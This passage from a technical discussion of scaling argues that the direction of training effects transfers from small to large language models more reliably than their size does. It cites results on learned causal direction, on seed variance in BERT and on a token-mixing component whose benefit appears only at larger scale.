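The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from small models to large ones. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained models with 25 million and 1 billion weights to learn which way causes run in a set of test worlds. One mixture of training data made the models learn some worlds backwards. At the larger size, this still happened in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the control data. But the average strength of what the models had learned fell by a factor of 4.4 with the control data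 and 2.3 with the other mixture. Of 17 worlds that the small model learned backwards, the large one learned only 6 backwards, about as many as expected by chance, but results for individual worlds had a correlation of 0.87 among small models with different seeds.

Variance shares carry over only if all the effects and the seed noise change by the same factor. An effect that shrinks by a factor of 4.4 contributes 19 times less variance, and one that shrinks by a factor of 2.3 contributes about 5 times less, so their shares would change even if both effects kept their direction. Seed noise also changes with model size. In Zhong and colleagues' BERT experiments, variance from pretraining seeds fell as models grew, while variance from fine-tuning seeds rose.

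Some effects are also easier to see in larger training runs. Allen-Zhu studied a small added component that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. At 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, its benefit to a standard transformer was indistinguishable from noise. In preliminary runs with 1 to 8 billion weights and 1 to 2 trillion tokens, the benefit was clear. A developer who tested it only at the smaller scale, even with several seeds, could easily have discarded it.
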